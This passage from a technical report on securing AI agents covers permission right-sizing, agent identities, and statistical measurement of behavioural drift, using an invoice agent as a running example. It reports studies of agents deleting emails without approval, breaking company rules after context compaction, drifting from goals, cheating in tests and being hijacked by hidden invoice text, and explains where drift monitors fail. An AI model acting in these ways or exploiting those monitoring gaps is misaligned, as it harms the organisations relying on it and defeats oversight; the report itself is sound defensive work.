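The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. If the active 4% of workers held an average number of permissions and used 17% of them, only about 0.7% of all permissions would be used, but the headline implies 4%. Both figures could be right if active workers held about 24% of all permissions, or if a few busy applications raised the average. Neither company explains the difference on its web page.

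More importantly, the study measured how much access people use, not how much agents use. It is still relevant to agents that borrow employees' accounts, because those agents receive the unused access too. Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026) states that agents "will exercise every capability available to them", but the study does not support that claim. The PocketOS agent made one disastrous request, though its token allowed hundreds of others.

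### Right-sizing the invoice agent

Right-sizing means reducing an agent's permissions to those its work requires. Suppose the invoice agent holds 40 permissions and used 6 of them in the past 90 days. It may still need some of the other 34, although Cyera claims that companies can revoke unused access "without anyone noticing". If the company revoked all 34 in September, and one was the permission to post unpaid invoices to the year-end accounts, it might notice the problem in January, when the agent has to post them.

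A 90-day record ending in September cannot contain a task that the agent performs only in January. Even if reviews fell on random dates, a 90-day record would include a given day of the year only about 25% of the time. The record can also miss work that has no fixed date. If the agent needs a permission *k* times a year on average, at random moments, the chance of seeing no use in 90 days is *e*^(−90*k*/365), or about 37% for a permission needed four times a year.

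Usage data shows that removing the 34 permissions would not have interrupted the agent's work in those 90 days. Deciding what to remove now requires someone who knows the accounts department's calendar. That person might sort the permissions like this:

| Unused permissions | Reason the agent has them | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | They came with a general finance role | Remove |
| 8 | They open folders the agent can also reach through a group | Remove, and take the agent out of the group |
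| 4 | They cancel or correct payments after a mistake | Grant on request, for an hour, with approval |
| 1 | It posts unpaid invoices at year-end | Grant in January, with an expiry date |

Deleting the eight duplicates would be wasted effort without the change to the group. Deleting one arrow lowers the agent's permission count, but a folder stays just as reachable if another path leads to it.

It would be sensible to disable the 29 unwanted permissions for a few weeks before deleting them, and to log any request that fails. A failed request may reveal a forgotten task or an attacker probing for access. Someone should also record why the year-end permission exists, or next September's reviewer will propose removing it again.

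The agent now has six standing permissions, 85% fewer than before. It can read the mailbox, query the ledger, look up purchase orders, draft payments, edit suppliers' addresses and export files. It still has every permission in the dangerous combination because it uses all of them. This is why the number of permissions is a poor measure of risk.

Use also does not prove that a permission is legitimate or suitably narrow. If an attacker had made the agent export the supplier list in August, the export permission would count as used. A permission covering sixty mail folders would count as fully used even if the agent read only one. The company has to check which folders, records and addresses the agent used. If every legitimate export in the logs went to the auditors, for example, that supports limiting the tool to their address.

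### Whose identity the agent uses

All of this analysis depends on knowing which actions were the agent's. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* reports that 43% of surveyed organisations relied on shared service accounts for agents, 31% let agents run under human users' identities, and some did both.

An agent can have its own identity, act for a signed-in employee through delegation, or use the employee's account directly. The arrangement affects what the agent can reach and what investigators can learn later.

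| Arrangement | Limit on access | Name in the records | Who answers for the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own identity | What administrators gave the agent | The agent | A named owner or sponsor |
| Delegation | The employee's access, narrowed by the consent | The employee, with the agent as the acting party | The employee for the request, the sponsor for the agent |
| Employee's account | Everything the employee can do | The employee | The employee, fairly or not |

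Letting an agent use an employee's account is the easiest option to set up but the worst for accountability, because the agent's actions are logged under the employee's name. Microsoft also has practical reasons for advising against ordinary user accounts for agents. Security rules that require a second login factor or an approved device do not work for agents, and a process that withdraws access when staff change jobs can cut an agent off by mistake.

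An agent with its own identity may still have broad access. Microsoft describes agents that work without a user present as having broad, company-wide access, while delegation limits an agent to the signed-in user's data. Compared with an agent that has its own identity, a delegated agent may therefore reach much less when working for a junior clerk, but could easily reach more when working for a finance director. Microsoft allows one agent to use both methods, so the invoice agent could process the shared mailbox under its own identity and switch to delegation when a clerk asks it to search the clerk's mail.

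Railway offers a smaller-scale form of delegation for coding agents that connect to its hosted MCP server. According to Abdelwahab, the user chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may access, and the agent receives short-lived tokens that are not stored on disk. This would have removed the kind of token that the PocketOS agent found. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to call, so his claim that a fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue" is too strong.

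Separate identities for agents make logs more useful only if investigators know how to read them. Microsoft says that the agentType field in Entra's audit log marks actions involving agents, but it also says in its FAQ that audit logs do not distinguish agents by default, and that actions by an agent's optional user account appear as a user's. A company should run a test agent and check what its logs record before relying on them in an investigation.

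Entra separates an agent's owner, who manages it technically, from its sponsor, who is responsible for its business purpose and decides whether it should continue to exist. Compass Security found that sponsors had almost no technical control, which limits the harm from a stolen sponsor account. Owners of a template, however, could add login credentials to it and then act as any agent made from it. The company should therefore protect a template owner's account at least as strictly as the most powerful agent made from that template.

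The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent a distinct identity with its own keys, and denying access to any agent missing from a trusted register. Investigators could then tell which agent changed a contract or exported a file, but not whether it was following a stranger's instructions. In the agencies' procurement scenario, the logs looked normal because the trusted agent had carried out the attacker's actions under its own name.

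## What counts as behavioural drift

Even when logs identify the right agent, checking whether it still acts as it did before requires a record of its past behaviour and a rule for deciding which differences matter.

Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how an agent acts on comparable tasks, relative to its baseline. Leaving out any part of this definition leads to mistakes.

### The parts of the definition

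An agent's actions vary from run to run, so one trace cannot represent its behaviour, but a company can measure how often it takes each action. Let *p*₀(*a* | *x*) be the share of baseline runs on task type *x* in which the agent takes action *a*, and *p*₁(*a* | *x*) the share in a later period. Drift is a persistent difference between the two that is too large to attribute to chance. A single new action, such as an invoice agent retrying a failed ledger query for the first time, does not count as drift.

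Detecting behavioural drift requires comparing similar tasks, because monthly totals also depend on the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent never exports files when it handles an ordinary invoice, but does so for 90% of auditors' requests. In a normal month with 990 invoices and 10 requests, it makes 9 exports. In a month with 900 invoices and 100 requests, it makes 90, although it handles each kind of task exactly as before. Totals can also hide a real change, which is a worse error. If the auditors ask for nothing in February and the agent makes 9 exports while handling ordinary invoices, the monthly total looks normal even though all 9 exports are unexplained.

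Someone has to decide which tasks are comparable. With 200 suppliers, sorting runs by supplier leaves about five runs per supplier each month, which is too few to show drift.

Behavioural drift has to be measured against a stated baseline, and researchers choose different ones. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) compares a system with its first 20 interactions, which shows whether it has changed since it started. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent under pressure with the same agent in a separate run without pressure, which shows the effect of the pressure. Analysts who don't name their baseline can disagree about the same traces, because an agent's behaviour may match last week's but differ from March's.

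A change in behaviour counts as drift only if it lasts. Suppose the invoice agent skips the ledger query in 2% of baseline runs. At about 33 runs a day, it will skip three or more queries on roughly 3% of days, or about once a month, even if its behaviour hasn't changed. If the days are independent, the chance of three such days in a row is about 1 in 46,000. Rath likewise counts drift only when a stability score stays low for three consecutive windows.

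### Changes that resemble drift

Five other changes are easy to confuse with behavioural drift. Some of them can cause it.

| Change | What changes | Does the trace show it? | Is it a security matter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Configuration drift | Settings move away from the approved ones | Only if the agent uses the new setting | Yes, if the change widens access or weakens a limit |
| Changed workload | The number or mix of tasks | Yes, in the totals, but not within one type of task | Usually not, though a flood of strange invoices could be an attack |
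| Model update | The model that chooses the actions | Only through its effects | Yes, until someone has tested the new model |
| Goal drift | The objective that the agent's actions serve | Often, but a failure to act is easy to miss | Yes, if the new objective leads to unauthorised or harmful actions |
| Hijacking | Whose instructions the agent follows | It shows the actions, which may look ordinary | Always |

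Configuration drift can occur without the agent doing anything. An export rule that somebody widened for the year-end audit is a security problem even if the agent never exports another file. An agent's behaviour can also drift while every setting stays as approved.

### Drift and breaches of policy

Statistical drift can occur without a breach of policy, and vice versa. If the invoice agent starts to query the ledger before it opens the attachment instead of afterwards, its traces change permanently but nobody is worse off. If the agent exports the supplier list to a stranger in one run out of 1,000, that is a serious breach, even though the agent may behave normally in the other 999.

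Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, similarly distinguish the structure of an exchange, meaning how strongly each message shapes the next, from the quality of the system's work. They point out that the structure can stay intact while the system does the wrong task, or change while its answers remain acceptable. They also note that rule checks miss problems no rule covers, and that monitors fitted to past behaviour miss drift outside the conditions they sampled.

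A company therefore needs to check for both breaches and drift, and should respond to each differently. One confirmed breach is enough to justify stopping the agent, whereas drift calls for an investigation, because the change may be an improvement.

### Goal drift in experiments

Arike and colleagues define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. It is measured against the agent's instructions rather than its past behaviour, which is the baseline for behavioural drift. The researchers infer the goal from what the agent does and make no claims about its internal state.

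In one study, AI agents managed a simulated investment fund with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. They then received news articles and emails that favoured the other objective but did not order them to switch. The drift score was the share of the budget that an agent put into stocks suited to its assigned objective without this pressure, minus the share under pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% scored 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the profit goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. More emphatic instructions reduced drift significantly in all four.

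The researchers also measured drift through inaction. In some runs, the agent had to pursue a temporary goal first and then sell the stocks it had bought for that purpose. An agent that kept them had drifted, but a trace contains no entry for a sale that never happened. Detecting this drift therefore requires knowing which action was due.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones resist the same pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 30-step test with models released up to late 2025. Only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, apart from minor fluctuations in other models. The paper's drift score can return to zero after a temporary lapse, whereas the earlier score is cumulative.

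The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and let them continue it for ten steps. Several carried on drifting, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept consistently to the original goal. All of these tests used the same GPT-4o-mini run, so the effect could be larger or smaller with another history. In a second simulation, set in an emergency room, the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting. Still, a company that replaces an agent's model and keeps the old conversation may keep some of the old behaviour too.

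### How agents lose their instructions

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches the limit, most agent software has a model summarise the work so far, discards the earlier text and continues from the summary, a process developers call compaction.

Suppose the invoice agent works in one session all week, and on Monday a clerk tells it not to draft payments to one supplier until she confirms. By Wednesday, a summary has replaced Monday's messages. The summary lists the supplier's unpaid invoice but omits the clerk's instruction, so the agent drafts the payment. The agent's code, model and permissions have not changed since Monday. An agent that starts a new session with its full instructions for each invoice avoids this problem, as long as each session is short.

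No summary can rule out such losses. *KVMem* (2026) explains that two different histories can produce the same summary, and an agent that sees only the summary cannot tell which one occurred. Whoever writes the summary would have to know in advance which details will matter.

#### The inbox experiment

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested this with an agent that could read and delete emails. They asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The software compacted the session once it passed 100,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes). The researchers then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion.

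The agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without approval in 30 of them afterwards. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was lost (37%). Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so losing the instruction explains much of the problem but not all.

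In a larger test, the researchers inserted instructions into long conversations and checked how many remained. The summarising methods kept 17% on average. Of 126 instructions that occurred naturally in coding tasks, no method kept more than 28.6%. The methods were least likely to keep instructions about how to carry out a task.

#### Which rules disappear

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks. Each session contained a company rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, then some harmless work, and finally a request that would break the rule. Software checked whether the agent's last tool call had the forbidden effect. With the full history available, no model broke a rule. After the history was compacted once, the models broke the rule in 30% of sessions on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

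Chen's evidence that the missing rule caused the violations is strong. GLM-5.1 obeyed the rule when given a long, uncompacted history. It broke the rule in 60% of trials when Chen removed the rule from the summary, and in none when Chen put it back. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of trials with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. A company that switches to a cheaper summarising model should therefore treat the switch as a change to the agent.

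Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 for rules against things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as deleting a production database. A general safety test could miss the problem because it tends to cover the second kind of rule. When Chen placed the rule in the system message, the standing instructions that some software preserves during compaction, violations did not rise.

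Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so 30% is probably a high estimate for software that allows longer ones. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%.

#### Results from realistic sessions

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found much better retention in real coding sessions. From 44 sessions they extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction, and the next summary kept 81% of them. Summaries dropped 6% of the product requirements, but about 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone.

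This is a better guide to everyday use than the 17% that Wang and colleagues report, because they inserted instructions into conversations on other subjects and mostly tested smaller models. But 44 coding sessions are weak evidence about agents in accounts departments. The study also did not measure whether the agents then broke the instructions they had lost.

Repeated compaction makes the losses worse. Salle and colleagues also had agents rebuild existing software under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two, although the summarization instructions explicitly said to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 lost far fewer rules than GPT-5.3-Codex. The timing of compaction made little difference to the test scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A company that measures only how many invoices its agent completes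 could therefore miss the loss of a rule.

#### Other causes and remedies

Agents may also stop following rules that are still in their context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran 4,416 trials with 12 models. Compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at the fifth turn of a conversation to 33% at the sixteenth, while compliance with instructions to do something stayed at 100%. Wang and Chen saw no violations before compaction, so length alone does not always have this effect. According to Gamage, following a positive instruction leaves examples in the conversation that reinforce it, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves none.

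Summaries can introduce errors as well as omit information. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes summaries that include plans the summarising model made up, which the agent then cannot tell apart from established facts. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) finds that agents can misjudge their progress in a task even when the earlier information is still available. An invoice agent that made this mistake might draft the same payment twice.

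The most direct remedy is to store rules outside the summary and add them back after each compaction. Chen's version reduced violations to zero in the main tests, though a message falsely claiming to come from the operator could still override the rule. Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect users' instructions in a separate list, which preserved more than 90% of them. Outsiders can also plant text that makes the summarising model omit a rule. For the most important rules, a limit in the tool's code is safer because no summary can remove it.

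### Rath's taxonomy and OWASP's rogue agents

Rath sorts drift by what deteriorates:

- **Semantic drift** is a gradual departure from the intent of the task. In Rath's example, a financial agent's reports begin to emphasise opportunities instead of risks.
- **Coordination drift** is a breakdown in how several agents work together, as when one that assigns work starts to favour certain others and creates a bottleneck.
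- **Behavioural drift** is the appearance of new strategies, such as storing interim results in the chat history instead of the memory tool.

The definition used here is broader than Rath's third category, as it covers all three categories whenever they change what agents do. Semantic drift is the hardest to see in a trace, because the financial agent might call the same tools in the same order and change only the text of its reports.

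Rath suggests three causes of drift: irrelevant material building up in the context, tasks that differ more and more from the model's training data, and feedback from an agent's earlier outputs into its later ones. These are reasonable hypotheses, but the paper's results come from 847 simulated workflows. The median of 73 interactions before drift appeared applies to that simulation and is not a sound basis for a company's review schedule.

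OWASP's (2025) list of the ten main security risks for agents focuses on harm, describing "rogue agents" in terms of misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a security vendor's summary of the entry, gives the example of an agent deleting production backups because this is the most effective way to cut costs. Such an agent could be rogue on its first day, before its behaviour has had time to drift, whereas Rath's financial agent has drifted without going rogue.

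OWASP lists agent goal hijacking as a separate risk, but the boundary is unclear. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* counts compromised agents as rogue and says that a hijacked agent can "drift from its intended purpose". Anyone reading an alert labelled "drift" needs to know which of these meanings the product uses.

### Four test cases

A model upgrade can cause drift even when it improves an agent. For example, a new model reads order numbers more accurately, so the invoice agent now queries the ledger once per invoice instead of two or three times. This is drift because the change is lasting and the invoices are comparable. Rath would not call it drift, since he defines drift as degradation. A neutral definition is more useful for monitoring because nobody can tell from the query count alone whether the agent has become more accurate or has stopped checking its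 work. To find out, someone has to run the new model on old invoices with known answers. If the results are good, the company approves the change and records a new baseline.

**An agent hijacked through its usual tools.** Hidden text in an invoice causes the agent to draft a payment to an attacker's account. The agent reads a message, queries the ledger and drafts a payment, as it does hundreds of times a month, and only the account number is wrong. This is a hijacking and a breach of policy, but one such run is not drift. It would become drift if the attacker also planted a note in the agent's memory that redirected later payments. PointGuard AI lists such behaviour, which persists after the malicious source has gone, among the signs of a rogue agent. A company that waits for a lasting change will miss the first theft, so it needs other ways to detect hijacked agents, which a later section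 assesses.

An agent that was unsafe from its first day has not drifted. The invoice agent, for example, has never compared bank details with the supplier's record, so a baseline made from its early traces would record the omission as normal. In the software-rebuilding test by Salle and colleagues, agents that cheated began to do so before the first compaction, so lost instructions cannot explain how the cheating started. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview cheated in most of its runs. Comparing such agents with their own past behaviour would not expose the problem, so someone has to check the baseline against company policy before using it.

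An agent can change too slowly for a rolling baseline to detect. Suppose the agent skips the ledger query in 1% of runs in January, and the rate rises by one percentage point every month. The monitoring software compares each month with the average of the previous two and raises an alert when the gap reaches five points. The gap settles at 1.5 points, so the software never raises an alert, even after two years, when the agent skips the query in a quarter of its runs. In general, if a rate rises by *s* points a month and the baseline averages the previous *n* months, the gap settles at *s*(*n* + 1)/2.

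This is drift relative to January but not relative to the rolling baseline, so the definition requires the baseline to be stated. A fixed January baseline would trigger the alert in June, but it would also keep flagging every legitimate change since January. The company can keep a rolling baseline for sudden changes and a fixed one that it replaces only after someone has reviewed and approved the new behaviour.

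## How drift is measured

To measure drift, a company chooses which features of a trace to record, picks a baseline, calculates how far recent behaviour is from it, and sets the distance at which the software raises an alert. A poor choice at any step can hide a harmful change or make normal behaviour look suspicious.

### Choosing features

The invoice agent's traces offer at least five kinds of feature, and each has a blind spot.

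| Feature | A change it reveals | A change it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools used | Exports rise from 1% to 10% of calls | The usual number of exports, sent to a stranger |
| Order of calls | The agent drafts a payment before it queries the ledger | A wrong account number in a draft made in the usual order |
| Arguments | The agent requests all suppliers instead of one | Harmful wording in a field that always varies, such as a comment |
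| Data volume | An export grows from 40 rows to 12,000 | A small file with one director's salary |
| Destinations | A file goes to an address the agent has never used | Theft through an approved address |

Tool counts are the easiest feature to collect but the weakest against an attacker who keeps to the agent's usual tools. The arguments passed to those tools are more informative. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares each argument separately. It records the argument's values in five base runs, identifies the arguments that matter for security, and checks whether each value has changed in runs that a stored memory may have biased. An invoice agent that used to send the ledger one supplier number and now sends a request for every supplier would stand out, even if its tool counts had not changed.

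Tools that were absent from the training data are a problem for some detectors. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) counts only calls to tools that appeared in the training data, so a run that uses only new tools produces the same row of zeros as a run that calls no tools. Another detector has a symbol for unknown tools, but no training run contained one, so the detector was never trained on that symbol. For the invoice agent, a simple solution is to count unknown tools as a separate category and raise an alert the first time one appears.

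Each extra feature recorded spreads the same calls across more categories. For example, four tools, ten destinations and five size bands make 200 combinations, most of which would be empty in a normal week.

### Choosing a baseline

A fixed baseline becomes outdated with every approved change. A rolling one can absorb a slow change without an alert, as happened with the agent that gradually stopped querying the ledger. It also absorbs sudden changes if nobody acts on the first alert. Suppose the baseline covers the previous eight weeks, and exports jump from 1% to 10% of calls. The first week shows a tenfold rise. After four weeks the baseline share is 5.5%, so the same behaviour looks like less than a twofold rise, and after eight weeks it looks normal. If the company then stops the extra exports, the return to 1% looks like drift.

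A peer-group baseline compares an agent with others that do the same job in the same period. If a company runs one invoice agent for each of its 12 subsidiaries, a year-end rise in exports affects all of them, so it raises no alert. The comparison can also expose an agent that has never checked bank details, provided the other 11 do.

Comparing an agent with its peers can miss drift because agents often change together. A new model, an edit to a shared template or the same malicious invoice sent to all 12 subsidiaries would change the whole group's behaviour, so no agent would look unusual. Peers may also differ for good reasons, such as one subsidiary having mostly foreign suppliers, and few companies have a dozen agents with the same job. A peer group is therefore best used alongside an agent's own history, to show whether a change affects one agent or the whole group.

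Whatever the baseline, the company needs to know how much behaviour varies when nothing has changed. *ProbeID* (2026), which checks whether MCP tools still behave as they did on approval, queries each tool twice at the start and treats the difference between the two passes as normal variation. The researchers then repeated the same script over 77 days. They found that a supply-chain change alters behaviour once and the new behaviour then persists, whereas the behaviour of a live service may stay constant, fluctuate within a range or diverge. By the end, 10 tools appeared to have drifted, but the researchers excluded three of them, one because the only change was on the computer doing the measuring and two because they belonged to the test harness. Monitoring software for agents can also report drift that did not occur if, for example, an update changes how the software writes its logs.

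A baseline can also be bad from the start. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for banks, sets four conditions for accepting one. The sample must cover the agent's documented tasks, including unusual and hostile inputs. Its runs must not vary too much. It must contain at least 500 runs for the riskiest agents, 200 for the middle tier and 50 for the lowest. People must judge at least 10% of the runs acceptable.

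The last condition is weaker than it looks. If 5 of 500 baseline runs contain a harmful action and reviewers read a random 50, they will miss all five about 59% of the time. Reviewers would do better to read every run that includes an export or a change to bank details, plus a random sample of the rest.

### Comparing shares of tool calls

Suppose the shared mailbox now receives many reminders and questions as well as invoices, so half of the agent's calls are to read mail. The company records the baseline share of each type of call and compares it with this week's share.

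| Call | Baseline share | This week's share | Contribution to the stability index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read mail | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.0053 |
| Query the ledger | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Draft a payment | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.0095 |
| Export a file | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.2072 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.2220 |

The last column uses the population stability index (PSI). Lenders use the PSI to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people whose data went into a credit-scoring model, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). If *p*₀ is an action's baseline share and *p*₁ its current share, then

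PSI = Σ (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ln(*p*₁/*p*₀).

Each term multiplies the change in a share by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old one, so every term is zero or positive. Exports contribute 0.09 × ln 10, or about 0.207.

Rules of thumb differ on whether the invoice agent's score of 0.22 is a significant shift. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, gives the usual bands, in which a score below 0.10 means little shift and one above 0.25 means a significant shift that requires action. The agent's score falls between the two. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the threshold for a significant change at 0.2, which the agent exceeds. Yurdakul objects that people use these benchmarks without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes.

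The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both sets of shares with their average, *m* = (*p*₀ + *p*₁)/2:

JSD = ½ Σ *p*₀ log₂(*p*₀/*m*) + ½ Σ *p*₁ log₂(*p*₁/*m*).

It runs from 0 bits for identical shares to 1 bit for shares with nothing in common. The invoice agent scores only about 0.033 bits, even though its exports have risen tenfold.

A chi-squared test takes account of the number of calls, *n*. Its statistic is

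χ² = *n* Σ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²/*p*₀,

which for this week's shares is about 0.823*n*. With four categories, an unchanged agent should exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time if *n* is large enough. At 200 calls the statistic is about 165, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

This test has the opposite weakness with very large samples. If reading mail fell from 50% to 49% and ledger queries rose from 30% to 31%, the result would become statistically significant at about 15,000 calls, even though the change is too small to matter to most people. Du Pisanie's team discusses this problem and proposes measuring the size of a change instead, including by the overlap between two distributions. For the invoice agent, adding the smaller share in each row gives an overlap of 0.91. That number is easy to interpret, but it doesn't show how serious the change is, since the agent may have been sending supplier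 lists to a stranger that week.

### How one score can hide a change

Suppose exports had stayed at 1%, but the agent had started to check orders more carefully, so ledger queries rose from 30% to 51% of calls and mail reading fell from 50% to 29%. The PSI would be about 0.23, almost the same as for the tenfold rise in exports. The Jensen-Shannon divergence would be about 0.040 bits, which is higher than for the rise in exports, even though this change is harmless.

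Both formulas correctly measure the distance between two sets of shares, but they don't account for what an export can do. Rare actions can also have only a small effect on a measure of overall similarity, even when they matter most. For example, a rise from 1% to 10% of calls shifts only 9 calls in every 100.

Changes can also cancel out in a summary. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two customer attributes that shift at once, one raising the predicted risk of default and the other lowering it, so the average risk stays the same. An analyst who watched only the average would wrongly conclude that the customers had not changed. Similarly, the invoice agent could export more but smaller files, leaving the total volume of data unchanged.

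A company should therefore check each action's contribution to the PSI before the total, and give dangerous actions their own counts and thresholds. For exports, it could raise an alert on any new destination or unusual weekly count. The PSI would still help detect broad changes that nobody thought to write a rule for.

### Twenty calls and two hundred

The shares above don't show how many calls they came from. This week's shares would mean 2 exports in a window of 20 calls, or 20 exports in a window of 200. Two exports could easily be a few hours' work, or one supplier's invoices for a month. The table shows what would happen by chance alone if the agent had not changed, assuming that calls are independent.

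| | 20 calls | 200 calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected exports | 0.2 | 2 |
| Chance of no exports | 82% | 13% |
| Usual range for mail reading (about 19 windows in 20) | 30% to 70% | 43% to 57% |
| Exports needed to keep false alarms below 2% of windows | 2 | 6 |
| Chance that this alarm catches a real rise to 10% | 61% | over 99.9% |

The fall in mail reading from 50% to 45% is unremarkable whether the window holds 20 calls or 200, but window size matters for exports. In about one in six 20-call windows, an unchanged agent makes exactly one export, which is 5% of its calls and five times the baseline share. Two exports are unusual enough to justify a look, but an agent whose export rate has risen to 10% will make fewer than two in 39% of these windows. With 200 calls, the company can keep the false alarm rate just as low and almost never miss a rise of this size.

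The PSI can also become infinite in small samples, because the formula takes the logarithm of zero if the agent makes no exports. An unchanged agent would make no exports in 82% of windows with 20 calls and in 13% of windows with 200. A common remedy is to add a small number to each count, but this can badly distort the shares. Adding half a call to each of the four categories turns 0 exports in 20 calls into a share of 2.3%, more than double the baseline.

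The chi-squared test is also unreliable here. For 20 calls, the statistic is about 16.5, and the standard approximation puts the chance of a result that extreme below 1 in 1,000. The true chance is about 1 in 60, which is how often an unchanged agent makes two or more exports. *Zero-disparity Distribution Synthesis* (2025) examines how many observations the approximation needs when all categories are equally common. With four categories, the largest error in the cumulative probabilities first fell below 0.02 at 77 observations. The invoice agent's categories are far from equally common, so the approximation needs more observations in its case.

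Simulation avoids the approximation. Using the method du Pisanie and colleagues describe, software draws 20 calls at random according to the baseline shares, calculates the chosen measure, and repeats this thousands of times. The threshold is the value that only 5% of the simulated windows exceed. It is different for windows of 200 calls, which is the main reason a single cut-off such as 0.25 cannot suit every agent.

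This still treats each call as an independent draw. But a draft usually follows a ledger query, so 200 calls from 50 runs contain less information than the 200 independent calls assumed in the table. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that statisticians should treat a deployed system's outputs as a dependent sequence, because earlier results and feedback shape later prompts. For the invoice agent, the simulation could draw whole runs from the baseline instead of individual calls, which would preserve the dependence between calls within each run.

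### Changes in order and changes over time

Shares ignore order, so an agent could start drafting every payment before checking the ledger without changing them at all. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, detects this. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Suppose a normal run is *read, query, draft*:

- *Read, draft, query* has a distance of 2.
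- *Read, query, query, draft* has a distance of 1.
- *Read, query, export, draft* also has a distance of 1.

Edit distance shares the main fault of the PSI because it gives the extra ledger query and the extra export the same score. A company can correct this by giving an inserted export a higher weight, say 10 instead of 1. If the software divides the distance by the length of the run, one export counts for much less in a run of 40 calls than in a run of 4. An agent with several legitimate ways to do a task needs several reference sequences, with each new run compared to the nearest.

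The measures so far compare one window with a baseline, so they can miss a small but permanent change, even if it becomes obvious as evidence accumulates. Change-point detection looks for the moment when a sequence of measurements moves from one pattern to another. In the general procedure Xie describes, an alarm goes off the first time a statistic calculated from all the data so far exceeds a limit. The operator chooses this limit to control false alarms under normal conditions.

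A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a classic statistic for this purpose. Let *x*ₜ be the measurement in period *t*, *μ*₀ its normal level, and *k* a small allowance for harmless variation. Starting from *C*₀ = 0,

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ*₀ − *k*),

and the alarm sounds when *C*ₜ exceeds a limit *h*. Good months pull the sum back towards zero, but it can't go below zero, so a long quiet period does not build up credit that hides a later problem.

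If *k* is 0.5 percentage points and *h* is 2 for the agent that normally skips the ledger query in 1% of runs, a permanent rise to 2% adds 0.5 to the sum each month and triggers the alarm in the fifth month. A monthly check that requires a gap of five points would never detect this change. In the earlier example, where the rate rose by one point every month from January, the sum reaches 0.5 in February, 2.0 in March and 4.5 in April, so the alarm sounds in April, when the agent is skipping the query in 4% of runs.

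A lower limit gives faster detection but more false alarms, and Xie describes this trade-off as central to the field. CUSUM also depends on *μ*₀ staying constant, so it shares the weaknesses of other fixed baselines. Xie notes research suggesting that fixed baselines may be inadequate when agents learn or face inputs that adapt to them. Whenever the company approves new behaviour, it has to reset both the sum and *μ*₀.

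### A composite index

Rath combines twelve measurements, in four groups of three, into an Agent Stability Index. Each measurement runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The index is a weighted sum of the four group averages.

| Group | Weight | Measurements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs; similarity of written reasoning; match between predicted and actual accuracy |
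| Tool usage | 0.25 | Choice of tools; order of calls; arguments |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Rate of agreement; number of messages needed to hand over a task; how closely agents keep to their roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Variation in answer length; new kinds of error; rate of human intervention |

The software calculates the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. Rath uses several of the measures described above, including the chi-squared statistic for tool choice and edit distance for call order. He does not explain how to convert these measures to a scale from 0 to 1, which is a serious gap because the chi-squared statistic grows with the number of calls.

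The index measures actions, but tool usage makes up only a quarter of its weight. If all three tool measurements fell to 0 while everything else stayed perfect, the index would be 0.75. The alarm is triggered only if the score is below 0.75, so an agent could completely change its tools, their order and their arguments without triggering it. Rath calls human intervention "the ultimate drift indicator", yet it accounts for only about 0.067 of the weight. The coordination group has no obvious meaning for the invoice agent, which works alone.

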